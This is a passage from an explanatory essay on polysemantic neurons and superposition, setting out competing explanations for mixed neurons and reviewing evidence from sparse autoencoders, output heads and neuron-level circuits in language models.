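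So frequency matters in the energy account too, once the network can trade accuracy for energy. In another experiment in the same paper, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent ReLU networks to reproduce the activity of other networks and varied which combinations of activity occurred. Removing the corner combinations made the codes less modular, and making them rarer had the same effect more slowly. A condition that depended only on range would not predict this gradual change.

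The four-corner example doesn't by itself explain why sparse sources share neurons. If the rare corner is the one where both sources are active, each source is active on 34 per cent of inputs. Without that corner, the sources exclude each other and p is about 1/3, which is above the threshold of 1/4, so mixing saves energy. For sources active on 1 per cent of inputs, separate neurons still use the least energy when we ignore the rare inputs where both are active. Tolerating errors should therefore not make such sources share neurons while neurons are plentiful.

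Error tolerance probably has a stronger effect on sources that nearly always appear together. Under the exact theorem, they get separate neurons as long as each is sometimes active alone. A network that ignored the rare inputs where only one is active could treat the pair as a single source, which would match the merged pairs that Elhage and colleagues describe.

### Predictions by supply, sparsity and co-activation

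In the rows for a layer with enough neurons, there are two binary sources that are equally likely to be active, and activity and weights are both penalized. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the calculations in this section and the previous one.

| Neurons | Activity of each source | Active together | Predicted code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | p below 1/2 | Sometimes, with exact read-out | One source per neuron | Proved for linear codes; similar trends simulated in nonlinear networks |
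| Enough | p below 1/4 | Never | One source per neuron, because of the read-out weights | Inferred; proved for equally likely categories |
| Enough | p between 1/4 and 1/2 | Never | Some mixed neurons | Proved for linear codes |
| Enough | p about 1/3 | Very rarely, with some error allowed | Some mixed neurons | Simulated in one example |
| Too few | Dense | As often as chance implies | One source per neuron, with other sources dropped | Simulated without an energy penalty; inferred with one |
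| Too few | Sparse | As often as chance implies | Shared neurons | Simulated without an energy penalty; inferred with a small one |
| Too few | Sparse | Rarely or never | Sharing with each other, in opposite directions if activity can be negative and on overlapping sets of neurons if it can't | Simulated for directions; inferred for nonnegative neurons |
| Too few | Sparse | Usually | Right angles if there is room, otherwise side by side or merged | Simulated for directions |

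## Mixed neurons without a shortage

The predictions so far go from the number of neurons to the kind of code. Researchers who study a trained network usually have to reason in the other direction. They find a neuron that responds to two unrelated things and want to know whether the layer is short of neurons. Earlier sections gave some reasons for caution. A rotation can mix neurons without any superposition, thresholded neurons can mix sources at no extra energy, and missing combinations of values can make mixing take less energy than keeping sources separate.

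*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, also lists noise during training as a possible cause of mixed neurons. Dropout, for example, silences random neurons at each step, which encourages a network to spread each source over several neurons. Those neurons may then carry other sources too. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) require stronger evidence for superposition than a list of what each neuron responds to. One has to show that more sources can be recovered from a layer than it has dimensions.

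### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that chance can put two sources on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the set-up in detail.

The network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without the offsets and with at least as many neurons as sources. Each training input has exactly one active source, with value 1. The objective adds an L1 penalty on the hidden activities, so the loss depends on how those activities align with the neurons' axes.

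Two kinds of code reach the same loss. One gives every source its own neuron, and the other lets some pairs of sources share a neuron with opposite signs, as in the opposed code of the first section. Sharing fails only when both sources in a pair are active, which never happens here, and it doesn't change the L1 penalty. Which code the network learns therefore depends on its random starting weights.

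Each source starts with a small weight on every neuron. Training enlarges each weight at a rate proportional to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks them all at the same constant rate, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. As the source's column of M approaches its full length, the growth slows and the penalty starts to shrink more of the weights, until only one is left, usually the one that started largest.

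Two given sources have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/n. If the two weights have the same sign, the sources interfere, and one or both weights soon drop to zero. If the signs differ, which happens half the time, nothing pushes the sources apart. There are about k²/2 pairs of sources, so the expected number of mixed neurons is roughly

k²/(4n).

The experiments used 256 sources and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of mixed neurons followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 mixed neurons when there are 256 neurons in total and 4 when there are 4,096, or sixteen for every source.

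The result depends on some unusual choices. A reader of the report objected that sources in the training data never occur together, and predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The reply was that most unrelated sources rarely occur together, but that the effect of co-activation still needed testing. The hidden activities can also be negative. A ReLU layer couldn't use the same opposed code without a baseline, so incidental mixing there would need another harmless kind of collision. The report suggests one, in which two sources never occur in the same context and the context shows which is active. L1 penalties on activity are also uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues found that neural noise can produce incidental mixing too.

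If mixing is incidental, retraining from new random weights should change which sources share a neuron. This is weak evidence on its own, because uncorrelated sources in superposition also change their arrangement from one network to the next. Finding a network of the same width with purer neurons and no higher loss would be stronger evidence. Incidental mixing allows such a network, but if there are too few neurons and sharing keeps the loss low, making the neurons purer should drop sources and raise the loss.

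*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) shows that changing a network's starting baselines can lead training to a different solution, even with the same objective. Networks trained with no L1 penalty, but with starting baselines that were negative on average, ended up with neurons about as pure as those of the best L1-trained network, and their loss was at least as low.

The *Incidental polysemanticity* report proposes intervening more directly by duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and resuming training. The aim is for each copy to specialise in one source. In the toy model, each attempt should work only about half the time, because the noise would determine which copy each source settles on, and both sources could settle on the same one.

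### Mixing that a read-out needs

A network may also mix two variables because a later step depends on their combination. The standard example is exclusive-or, where a and b are each 0 or 1 and a read-out must respond when exactly one of them is 1.

A linear read-out with a threshold can't detect when exactly one of a and b is active if it has only one neuron for a and one for b. Its weighted sum, w₁a + w₂b + c, would have to be positive for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the sums for the first two inputs would then give a positive total, and adding the sums for the other two would give a negative one. This is impossible because both totals equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c.

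Adding a neuron with activity a + b doesn't help, because the read-out could already compute that sum. A nonlinear mixture does. The neuron

z₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

is active only when both variables are 1, and a + b − 2z₃ is exactly the exclusive-or. With this third neuron, a linear read-out can compute all sixteen yes-or-no functions of the two variables. From the pure neurons alone it can compute fourteen. The layer now has three neurons for two variables, so nothing forced it to mix them.

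Multiplying two inputs, x and y, can also produce mixed neurons. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a ReLU layer can approximate the product with some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. These neurons are mixed if x and y are the sources, though one could instead treat the sum and difference as the sources.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued that neurons in the prefrontal cortex mix variables for this reason. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. The task had 24 conditions, each a combination of three variables: the first object, the second object, and whether the memory test was recognition or recall.

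To measure how flexible the code was, Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two classes a linear read-out could learn. With enough neurons, the estimate reached the maximum of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Simulated pure neurons with matching noise allowed fewer than 2⁸, or 256. (The recorded population was too small to reach the maximum, so they enlarged it with artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels in real responses.)

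They also added noise that removed each neuron's average preference for one variable while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still recover that variable from the whole population. When the monkeys made errors in the recall task, a read-out could learn fewer classifications. This links the mixed code to performance, but it doesn't prove that the animals failed because the code had changed.

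Nonlinear mixing may also protect against noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) found that it often produces far fewer decoding errors than pure coding for the same number of spikes. The first section's example of four shapes in four colours shows how this can happen. The pure code has eight neurons, and any stimulus activates two of them at level 1. Two stimuli that differ only in colour have activity patterns a squared distance of 2 apart. A code with one neuron for each of the 16 combinations, active at level √2, uses the same activity energy but puts every pair of stimuli a squared distance of 4 apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another. This code needs twice as many neurons as the pure code, whereas a shortage of neurons would be expected to favour a code that needs fewer.

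Other kinds of mixing don't have this benefit. Shi and colleagues describe work by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which neurons average their responses to two stimuli. This averaging made the individual stimuli harder to recover from noisy activity, and it reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' gain did. It is also unclear how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited amounts in both areas, with more in the prefrontal cortex.

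How often the variables are active together helps to distinguish this explanation from superposition. Sharing neurons to save space works when sources are rarely active together, but in the monkeys' task all three variables have a value on every trial. Another test is to remove the part of the neural activity that depends on combinations of variables and keep what each variable contributes separately. If the mixing is useful, a read-out for exclusive-or should then fail, while read-outs for the single variables should still work. Under superposition, the effects of most combinations interfere with the read-out, so removing them should do little harm.

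### Mixing to strengthen an output

One researcher found another kind of mixing, *symmetric mixtures*, in a small network trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). The network represented numbers as waves at two frequencies. Its embedding had four columns, enough to keep the frequencies separate, but each column mixed both. The next layer's weights were all close to 1 or −1, and rounding them to exactly these values lowered the loss.

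The researcher could undo the mixture by multiplying the embedding by a fixed matrix and compensating in the next layer. This left the output unchanged, but each column now held a single frequency, and many of the next layer's weights became zero.

The proposed explanation starts from the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the correct answer's lead over the others grows, so a network that already answers correctly can still gain from larger outputs. Now suppose no weight can be larger than 1. Two pure neurons can pass on s₁ and s₂ only at their original strength. The mixed neurons

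z₁ = s₁ + s₂, z₂ = s₁ − s₂

do better, because z₁ + z₂ = 2s₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2s₂. Both outputs are twice as strong, and the sources don't interfere. With N neurons and a suitable pattern of plus and minus signs (a Hadamard matrix), the outputs can be N times as strong.

The weak point of this explanation is the limit on each weight. The researcher names weight decay and layer normalisation as likely causes, but rotating a code doesn't change the weight-decay penalty. Pure neurons with weights of √2 would have the same sum of squares as the mixed ones and give equally strong outputs. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't favour mixing, and the explanation needs something that limits weights individually. The embedding also has no activation function of its own, so its columns aren't clearly neurons in the sense of the first section. The evidence so far is one small trained network and some solutions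 built by hand.

If the mixing is of this kind, a single invertible matrix will separate all the sources, as one does for the rotated code. No such matrix exists for a layer that represents more independent sources than it has dimensions. Training with squared error should also remove the incentive to mix, since increasing an output stops helping once it matches its target.

### A variable that nobody measured

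A neuron that encodes only one source can look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with a linear recurrent network that had to report the displacement of three objects from a moving animal. In half the rooms the objects lay in random places, and in the other half they clustered along a random line. Their positions were therefore correlated, but every combination could still occur. As the energy account predicts, the network learned a modular code, in which each neuron encoded one object.

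Dorrell and colleagues then left one of the three objects out of their analysis of the neurons. The neurons that encoded this object now appeared to respond to both of the others, because its position was correlated with theirs.

To calculate the size of this effect in a simplified case, suppose three variables each have variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a neuron encodes only the third variable. If a researcher fits the neuron's activity with the first two, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 1/3 and explains a third of the neuron's variance. With enough data, both weights would be highly significant, even though the neuron depends on neither variable.

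Dorrell and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the mixed neurons that Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) reported in the entorhinal cortex, which seemed to respond to combinations of position, heading direction and speed. They don't think it explains all of them. There is good evidence that some neurons really do combine position and velocity to update the grid cells' estimate of where the animal is.

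Researchers can make similar mistakes with artificial networks. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a language-model neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs only share a word form, such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money. Researchers can also leave a concept off the list of sources because they don't recognise it. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both when the gas warmed up and when it mixed with another gas, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics might well call that neuron mixed.

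The remedy is to measure the missing variable and hold it fixed, or to use data where it varies independently of the others. In the rooms with randomly placed objects, a neuron that encodes the third object should show no tuning to the first two, while a neuron that really mixes sources would still respond to both of them.

### Widening the layer

Adding neurons gives a test that applies to all of these explanations, because they differ in how mixing should change with width.

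| Cause of mixing | Effect of adding neurons | When mixing should end |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Falls once the sources no longer have to share | When n reaches k, if energy or another incentive favours pure neurons |
| Chance at the start of training | Number of mixed neurons halves with each doubling of n | When n is roughly k² |
| A read-out that needs combinations | Need not fall, and may rise | When later layers no longer need the combinations |
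| Stronger outputs | Need not fall, and may spread over more neurons | When larger outputs no longer help |
| An unmeasured variable | None | When researchers measure the variable |

Toy models support the first row, at least for directions. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment with the classification networks from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became orthogonal, and all 1,000 adversarial attacks, which exploit interference between classes, failed. But orthogonal directions don't have to align with individual neurons, so neurons can still be mixed without superposition.

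A drop in mixing as a layer widens doesn't prove that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, since incidental mixing also becomes rarer in wider layers. The two explanations differ most when neurons outnumber sources (n > k). With 256 sources and 1,024 neurons, a shortage can't explain any mixing, but the formula for chance collisions still gives about 16 mixed neurons. In the monkeys' neurons, where mixing was useful, the number of classifications a read-out could learn increased with population size until it reached its maximum.

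The test is hard to apply to a real network because nobody knows k, the number of sources. A wider layer may also represent sources that a narrower one dropped, as happened in the networks of Guo and colleagues. With 10,000 sources, doubling a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons might leave most neurons mixed even if a shortage is the cause, because sources would still outnumber neurons. Mixing that persists in a wider layer is strong evidence against a shortage only when k is known, as it is in a toy model. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have not yet measured how much rotation, training noise and superposition each contribute to the mixed neurons of any trained model.

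## Which regime describes large models

Nobody has a list of the sources in a trained language model, so researchers can't directly compare k with n. For a given layer, they can still ask whether the sources that later layers use outnumber its neurons, how often those sources are active, and whether training penalises activity or only weights.

The regime may differ between parts of the same model. In a transformer, each feed-forward block reads the residual stream, expands it into a wider layer of neurons, applies an activation function and adds the result back to the stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and each of the 26 feed-forward layers has 9,216 neurons, which makes 239,616 neurons in all, the total given in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

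### What training penalises

Developers usually train language models with weight decay but no penalty on activity, so one condition of the energy account is usually missing. When Whittington and colleagues removed the activity penalty from their networks, the neurons mixed sources. The weight decay serves mainly to keep training stable, according to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

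Weight decay is at best a partial substitute. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of a neuron's weighted input is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights, so weight decay does limit variance. But in the energy account, mixing takes a lot of energy because of the baseline, which raises a neuron's mean activity without changing its variance.

The residual stream fits the theory less well than the feed-forward neurons do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation singles out its coordinates. Its activities can also be negative. Most models rescale the stream before each block reads it, which can act partly like an activity penalty, because when the vector's length is fixed, a larger baseline leaves less activity for the sources. But a code that can go below zero needs no baseline, so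 the energy account gives no reason to expect one source per coordinate in the residual stream.

The feed-forward neurons of the original transformer used ReLUs, which kept their activity nonnegative. The gated neurons in many newer models, including Llama 3, can also have negative activity because they multiply two numbers, one of which can have either sign. Sources can therefore share a gated neuron with less activity. The neuron can rest at zero and represent one source with positive activity and another with negative activity, without the baseline that a nonnegative neuron would need.

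Weight decay can reduce superposition by making networks represent fewer sources, rather than by making neurons purer. Liu and colleagues trained toy compression networks with 1,000 sources and 10 to 100 dimensions. Under strong weight decay, the networks represented roughly as many sources as they had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. When training instead pulled every source's direction towards length 1, the networks represented nearly all the sources.

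So ordinary language models don't meet the conditions under which the energy theorems predict modular codes. Their neurons could still be pure for other reasons.

### More tokens than dimensions

A shortage of dimensions is easiest to establish at the end of the network. The last step, the *language-model head*, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and uses it to turn the final residual stream into a score for that token. The vocabulary has more than fifty thousand tokens, and the stream has at most a few thousand dimensions. If tokens are the sources, as Liu and colleagues assume, sources outnumber dimensions by construction.

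Tokens are also sparse. In the texts that Liu and colleagues counted, a token's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/rank. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this rule exactly, the most common token would make up about 9 per cent of the text and the thousandth about 0.009 per cent. Tokens are also mutually exclusive, since exactly one comes next, and this makes it even easier for them to share neurons.

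Liu and colleagues examined the heads of models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row of any head had a length near zero, so the heads represented every token. With the rows scaled to length 1, the average squared overlap between two rows fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the width of the residual stream. The points were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a curve to them.

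This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. For any k vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(k − n) / (n(k − 1)),

which is close to 1/n when k is much larger than n. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so an untrained head would show the same trend. The result tells us that training spreads the tokens over the available space instead of bunching them together. It doesn't tell us that training found a clever arrangement.

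How loss falls with width is a better test, because dropping sources and sharing dimensions predict different curves. Suppose a model represented only the n most common of 50,000 tokens. In the toy model, the loss would be proportional to the total frequency of the tokens it dropped, and doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower the loss by only about 18 per cent. If the model represented every token and the loss came from interference, doubling the width would halve the loss.

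Liu and colleagues evaluated the four families on four collections of text and fitted the losses as the sum of a term that depends on width and a constant for everything else. The width term fell as n to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), or about 47 per cent for each doubling. They inferred a similar exponent, −0.88 (± 0.06), from the published results for Chinchilla, a series of DeepMind models. Both exponents are much closer to what interference predicts.

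Such an exponent could have other causes. The fit allows a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues concede that the loss due to limited depth may shrink at a similar rate. If so, the data can't separate the effects of width and depth. Their toy model has no transformer layers, and Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the head, not the layers before it.

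I think the output head is a good example of superposition among directions, mostly because the vocabulary is so large that the models would otherwise have to drop tokens, and they don't. This is not evidence about feed-forward neurons.

### Counting sources inside the network

For the layers before the head, researchers estimate sources with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a larger set of units called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time. Each latent has a direction in the layer, and researchers treat the latent as a candidate source.

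In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 latents. Shi and colleagues list much larger dictionaries (sets of latents) for later models, with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. The Claude study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, claims only that toy networks show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations".

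These figures are dictionary sizes, which researchers choose before training. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, warn that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million sources. SAEBench, a standard comparison of sparse autoencoders, includes dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The smallest has fewer than half as many latents as a feed-forward layer in the model has neurons, and the largest has seven times as many. Equating latents with sources would therefore imply a shortage of neurons with the largest dictionary but not with the smallest.

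Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to reduce this dependence by weighting latents by their use. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective number of sources is then

F = exp(−the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ).

If 1,000 latents are equally active, F is 1,000. If ten of them account for 90 per cent of the activity and the other 990 share the rest equally, F is about 22.

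In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 21,000 latents were active for one early feed-forward block. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in its text but as 10,000, "20× neurons", in a caption. A ratio of 20 implies about 500 neurons, which matches the block's 512 output dimensions rather than its 2,048 hidden neurons. Dividing the two counts by 2,048 gives about 3 and 5 sources per hidden neuron. The effective number peaked in this early block, fell in the middle of the network and rose again later. It was lowest for the attention layers.

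Two checks support the measure. In toy networks with known sources, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. The measure also doesn't always indicate superposition. When Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, the effective number of sources never rose above the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed when they compressed the models further. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity in these tasks.

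The absolute numbers are less reliable. On a small task with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way. Because of the weighting, rare sources also add little to the count, and these are the sources that should share neurons according to the superposition account.

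A latent can be active without being useful to the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Changing the activity along that direction barely affected the model's output, except at the first token. When the researchers also trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output, it assigned only two latents to the cluster. The second count is surely the better one for judging whether a layer is short of neurons.

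### How sparse the sources are

Measurements of sparsity inside the network have the same weakness. Some sparse autoencoders fix the number of active latents in advance, and others control it through a penalty. For each layer, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the autoencoder whose number of active latents is closest to 100. Because 100 was a chosen target, it can't be used to estimate how many sources are active in the model.

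We can still ask how many sources would fit if the figure were about right. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can represent exponentially many sources and still let a linear read-out recover them, but its width limits how many can be active at once. Shi and colleagues report that the width needed for one linear map to recover every combination grows nearly as the square of the number of active sources. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a hundred active sources would need about 10,000 dimensions. A decoder that searches for a sparse solution needs far fewer. For a hundred active sources out of a million, the compressed-sensing formula gives about 920 dimensions if its constant is 1.

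Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions lie between these figures. Whether its residual stream could carry a million sources therefore depends on how later layers read it, and on whether they must handle every combination of sources or only the combinations common in text. Most specific sources are probably rare, given the statistics of language, but nobody has measured their activity probabilities independently of a dictionary's settings.

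### Plausible latents from random networks

Sparse autoencoders also find plausible latents in transformers with random weights. On one SAEBench test, which measures whether removing a few latents removes one concept and spares others, autoencoders scored higher on a random transformer than on a trained one. SAEBench's developers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the test scores each model relative to its own ability to detect the concepts, which is much lower in the random model.

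A random network's activity still depends on the input text, and random directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles to each other, so many properties of the text can be read from that activity. A plausible latent may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

Other controls keep the trained model but hold the autoencoder's directions at or near their random starting values. Shi and colleagues collect the results of both kinds:

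| Test | Trained | Control | What the control leaves random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess properties that a latent detects | 0.48 | 0.11 | the transformer |
| Reconstruction of the chess board | 0.85 | 0.01 | the transformer |
| Predicting a latent's activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 | directions in the autoencoder |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | directions in the autoencoder |
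| Changing one attribute by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 | directions in the autoencoder |

The chess results are the best reply to the critics, because the true state of the board is known and autoencoders recover far more of it from a trained transformer than from a random one. Trained directions also did much better than random ones in an experiment on GPT-2 small, where researchers edited latents to change which person's name the model outputs. The high scores of the controls with random directions show that a latent with a good description need not correspond to a source that the model uses. But these controls still train the autoencoder's other parameters, so their scores don't show that training is pointless.

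Dictionaries can miss sources as well as invent them. In the chess model, linear probes scored 0.98 on both tests, well above the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder one latent per direction. When the sources were equally frequent, two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. Another design recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well almost regardless of how many of the sources it finds.

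Even real overlap between directions may have a cause other than crowding. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align the directions of concepts with related meanings so that those concepts can share information, instead of keeping all directions nearly at right angles. The evidence covers a fairly small set of concepts that have human ratings.

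Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and note that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition. It does seem to be unproven, but it is more likely than not in the residual stream, because the output head needs tens of thousands of directions and trained models contain many more readable properties than they could hold at one per dimension. Estimates of the number of sources could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

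### Neurons that seem to have one job

Feed-forward neurons need to be considered separately, because a crowded residual stream can feed a much wider layer. Before the large dictionaries, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for sources in these neurons by training probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than a hundred properties of text in the Pythia models.

According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons in the middle layers responded to a single broad context, such as French text or program code. Neurons in early layers responded to particular compound words but also to unrelated word sequences. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other combinations tested. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition but did not claim to have shown that sources outnumber neurons.

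A neuron dedicated to one source isn't always important to the model. Silencing a neuron dedicated to French raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may encode French in many neurons, which a modular code allows.

Newer work makes a stronger case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs. They replaced the activity of every other unit with that unit's average. With about 200 feed-forward neurons left intact, the model behaved almost as before, and the same number of sparse-autoencoder latents did no better.

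Earlier comparisons favoured latents partly because researchers measured the output of the feed-forward block, after it had mixed its neurons' activations back into the residual stream. Circuits built from those output coordinates needed about a hundred times as many units as circuits built from the neurons. We would expect this if the activation function makes the neurons' axes special and nothing makes the output's axes special.

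Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones, and these fell into groups for "Texas", "capital" and similar ideas. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

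These experiments show that a few neurons can carry a computation. They can't show that each neuron has only one source, because a narrow task activates few sources. A neuron used for state capitals could also be used for something unrelated in a cookery text, and an experiment on capitals would not reveal it. The descriptions can't show it either, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron.

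The evidence on feed-forward neurons is mixed. Some neurons look dedicated to one source, while others clearly respond to several. Nobody has counted the useful sources for these layers, so we don't know whether neurons are shared because there are fewer neurons than sources.

### Making models more modular

If models share neurons because it lowers their loss, forcing them to stop should raise it. Liu and colleagues found that, among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

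In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks became smaller and easier to understand, and often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. Sparser weights also made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

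Sparse weights don't prevent mixing, since a neuron with two inputs can still combine two sources. An earlier method, which Elhage and colleagues described in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), acted on activity instead. It used an activation function that makes strong activity in one neuron suppress the others in its layer. In blinded tests, more neurons seemed to respond to one recognisable property, with little or no loss in performance. But there were signs that the change had made other sources harder to find, so a higher share of pure neurons may come with worse mixing elsewhere.

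Neither method tests the energy account directly, because neither penalises the squared activity of nonnegative neurons. Such a penalty could also make the model drop sources if the layer has too few neurons.

Adding neurons avoids that problem. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several, each with fewer inputs, without changing the number of nonzero weights. On Boolean logic tasks, this reduced mixing and raised accuracy, especially when many sources had been sharing neurons. Wider versions of several image classifiers also improved. Random splits did nearly as well as planned ones, which suggests that the extra neurons mattered more than how the inputs were divided.

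Mixture-of-experts models contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few, so they could have more neurons without much more computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such models would have less superposition, because replacing one shared neuron with several dedicated ones adds little computation if most of them stay inactive. Routing could also make a source active more often within the expert that handles it. Suppose each of 64 experts receives an equal share of the tokens and one expert receives every token on which a certain source is active. A source with an activity probability of 0.0001 overall then has a probability of 0.0064 within that expert, and the expert has fewer sources to represent.

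Arora and colleagues likewise suggest that gated layers and mixtures of experts push models towards sparser neurons, but they offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of Elhage and colleagues' prediction.

### Frequent sources and rare ones

A layer can give some sources their own neurons and have the rest share. For example, a layer might have 10,000 neurons and a million sources whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as those of tokens roughly are. Giving one neuron to each of the 5,000 most frequent sources would cover about 63 per cent of the times a source is active. Giving the other 5,000 neurons to the next 5,000 sources would raise this only to 68 per cent. If the remaining 995,000 sources can instead share those neurons without too much interference, the layer could represent some of the other 37 per cent.

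This calculation treats every occurrence as equally important, and the true frequencies inside a model are unknown. But its result fits toy networks, where the most important sources are the last to share neurons. In Liu and colleagues' networks, frequent sources also had longer vectors, which overlapped less than those of rare sources.

The Pythia results suggest the same thing. Some neurons looked dedicated to French text or program code, which are broad contexts that recur for many tokens at a time. The neurons that detected particular compound words, which are much rarer, also responded to other things. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the two kinds of source were in different layers and differ in more than frequency.

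A mixed arrangement would also help reconcile the work on neurons with the work on dictionaries. Arora and colleagues studied grammar and well-known places, which come up often, whereas the largest dictionaries are meant to find sources that smaller ones miss. But the methods could also produce part of this pattern. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of their artificial sources much more frequent than others, two common autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all belonging to the most frequent sources.
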